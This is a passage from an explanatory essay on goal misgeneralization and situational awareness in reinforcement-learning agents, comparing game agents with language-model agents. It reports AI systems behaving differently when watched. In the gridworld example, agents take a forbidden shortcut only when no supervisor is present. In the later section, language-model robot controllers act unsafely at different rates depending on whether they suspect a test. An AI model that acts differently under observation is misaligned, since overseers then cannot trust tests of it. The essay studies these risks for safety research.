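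The preferences were still far from random. Brown and Young trained 108 agents on one goal or on two in succession, then let each choose between pairs of objects in 276 kinds of maze. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Goals from the first stage of training also still influenced agents after the second. Training history is therefore more important than parameter count for forecasting which goals a larger agent will pursue.

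The training objective also affects goal misgeneralization. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one level out of a thousand. An agent that ignores the coin loses its whole return on that level but only about 0.1% of its average return, so training may never correct the behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that aims to minimize the worst shortfall from the best possible return, instead of maximizing the average return. In simple grid worlds, methods based on this idea were more robust to goal misgeneralization than standard training, though they did not always find the ideal policy.

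The CoinRun result is a specific reason to worry about larger agents. If the training tasks don't distinguish the intended goal from a simpler one, a network of any size may learn the simpler one.

### Situational awareness

Some of the most serious worries concern systems that behave well only because they know they are in training. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) use the term "situational awareness" for the ability to recognize which parts of one's general knowledge apply to oneself and one's current context, and to use them to choose actions. A system with a high degree of situational awareness would know, for instance, that it is a machine learning system, how its developers probably trained it, and which behaviour its supervisors are looking for. The definition is about behaviour and does not require consciousness.

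Language models can get this knowledge from their training text. *Taken out of context* (2023) points out that this text includes papers, code and social media posts about how people train and test language models, and suggests that situational awareness could emerge at a certain scale. Ngo and colleagues report that a March 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about its own architecture and training.

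A network that learns StarPilot from scratch has no such source:

| Requirement | An ordinary game agent | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The screen looks the same in training, testing and use | The observations would have to differ, or describe how people train agents |
| Memory | The agent starts each episode afresh | It would need to remember earlier episodes if the evidence is spread over several |
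| Outputs | It can play differently if it has a reason to | Usually nothing |
| Tasks | Knowledge about training earns no points | The knowledge would have to change which action earns the most reward |

The first row is decisive on its own, because a network of any size will behave the same way in tests and in normal use if the observations have the same distribution in both. If one episode in ten is a test, the agent can at best assign every episode a 10% chance of being a test.

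*Scheming AIs* (2023) suggests dividing situational awareness into simpler components, such as the ability to tell inputs from different stages of training apart. An experimenter can check whether the observations contain the information this requires by training a separate classifier on labelled examples from two stages. If the classifier can't distinguish the stages, the agent probably can't either. If it can, the next step is to check whether learning the difference would help the agent earn more reward.

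When both the information and the incentive are present, small systems can learn a narrow version of this behaviour. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), small agents that could see whether a supervisor was present learned to take a forbidden short cut only when it was absent. But systems don't always learn such behaviour. *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues, 2025) found that standard training did not produce a conditional behaviour, even though similar networks could be taught it directly. An agent can also react to a visible supervisor without knowing what a supervisor or a training run is.

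Agents built on language models bring that broader knowledge with them, so they don't have to learn what a test is in the simulator. *SayDo* (2026) tested such models as robot controllers on hazardous tasks. Among episodes with visible reasoning, the models appeared to suspect a test in 19% of those that consisted of a single reply and in 6% of those in which they controlled a simulated robot step by step. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test and in 39% of those in which it did not.

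### Could a rich enough environment supply the knowledge?

Some researchers would reject the contrast between text and games. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reward is enough* that maximizing reward is enough to produce the abilities people associate with intelligence, including knowledge and perception. On this view, an agent would eventually learn to understand its own situation if it needed that understanding to earn more reward.

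*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) describes how that might happen. Humans worked out from evidence around them that evolution had produced them, and an advanced system might similarly deduce from its environment that some process is selecting it for certain behaviour. It could do so without knowing about the training program itself.

The theorem that general agents must contain world models gives this view some support, but it concerns only how the agent's environment responds to its actions. A perfect model of CoinRun includes the monsters, the lava and the limit of 1,000 steps per level, but not the computer that runs the game or the people who judge the result. Richens and colleagues also point out that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one, and moving an agent from training to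 real use often changes its environment.

The comparison with evolution has a similar limit. Humans discovered evolution by studying fossils, breeding animals and comparing species, all of which were part of their world. A game agent could make the equivalent discovery about its training only if its world contained traces of that training and its tasks rewarded investigating them.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how rich the environment is, and both sides could accept that size alone is not enough. In an earlier version of their paper, Ngo and colleagues imagine a network that first learns to predict text and other data, then learns by reinforcement to carry out a wide range of tasks through ordinary language and computer interfaces. Such an agent would have the information and the incentive to develop situational awareness. We can't infer anything about it from a StarPilot agent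 that shows no situational awareness, because a StarPilot agent of any size would lack the means to show it.
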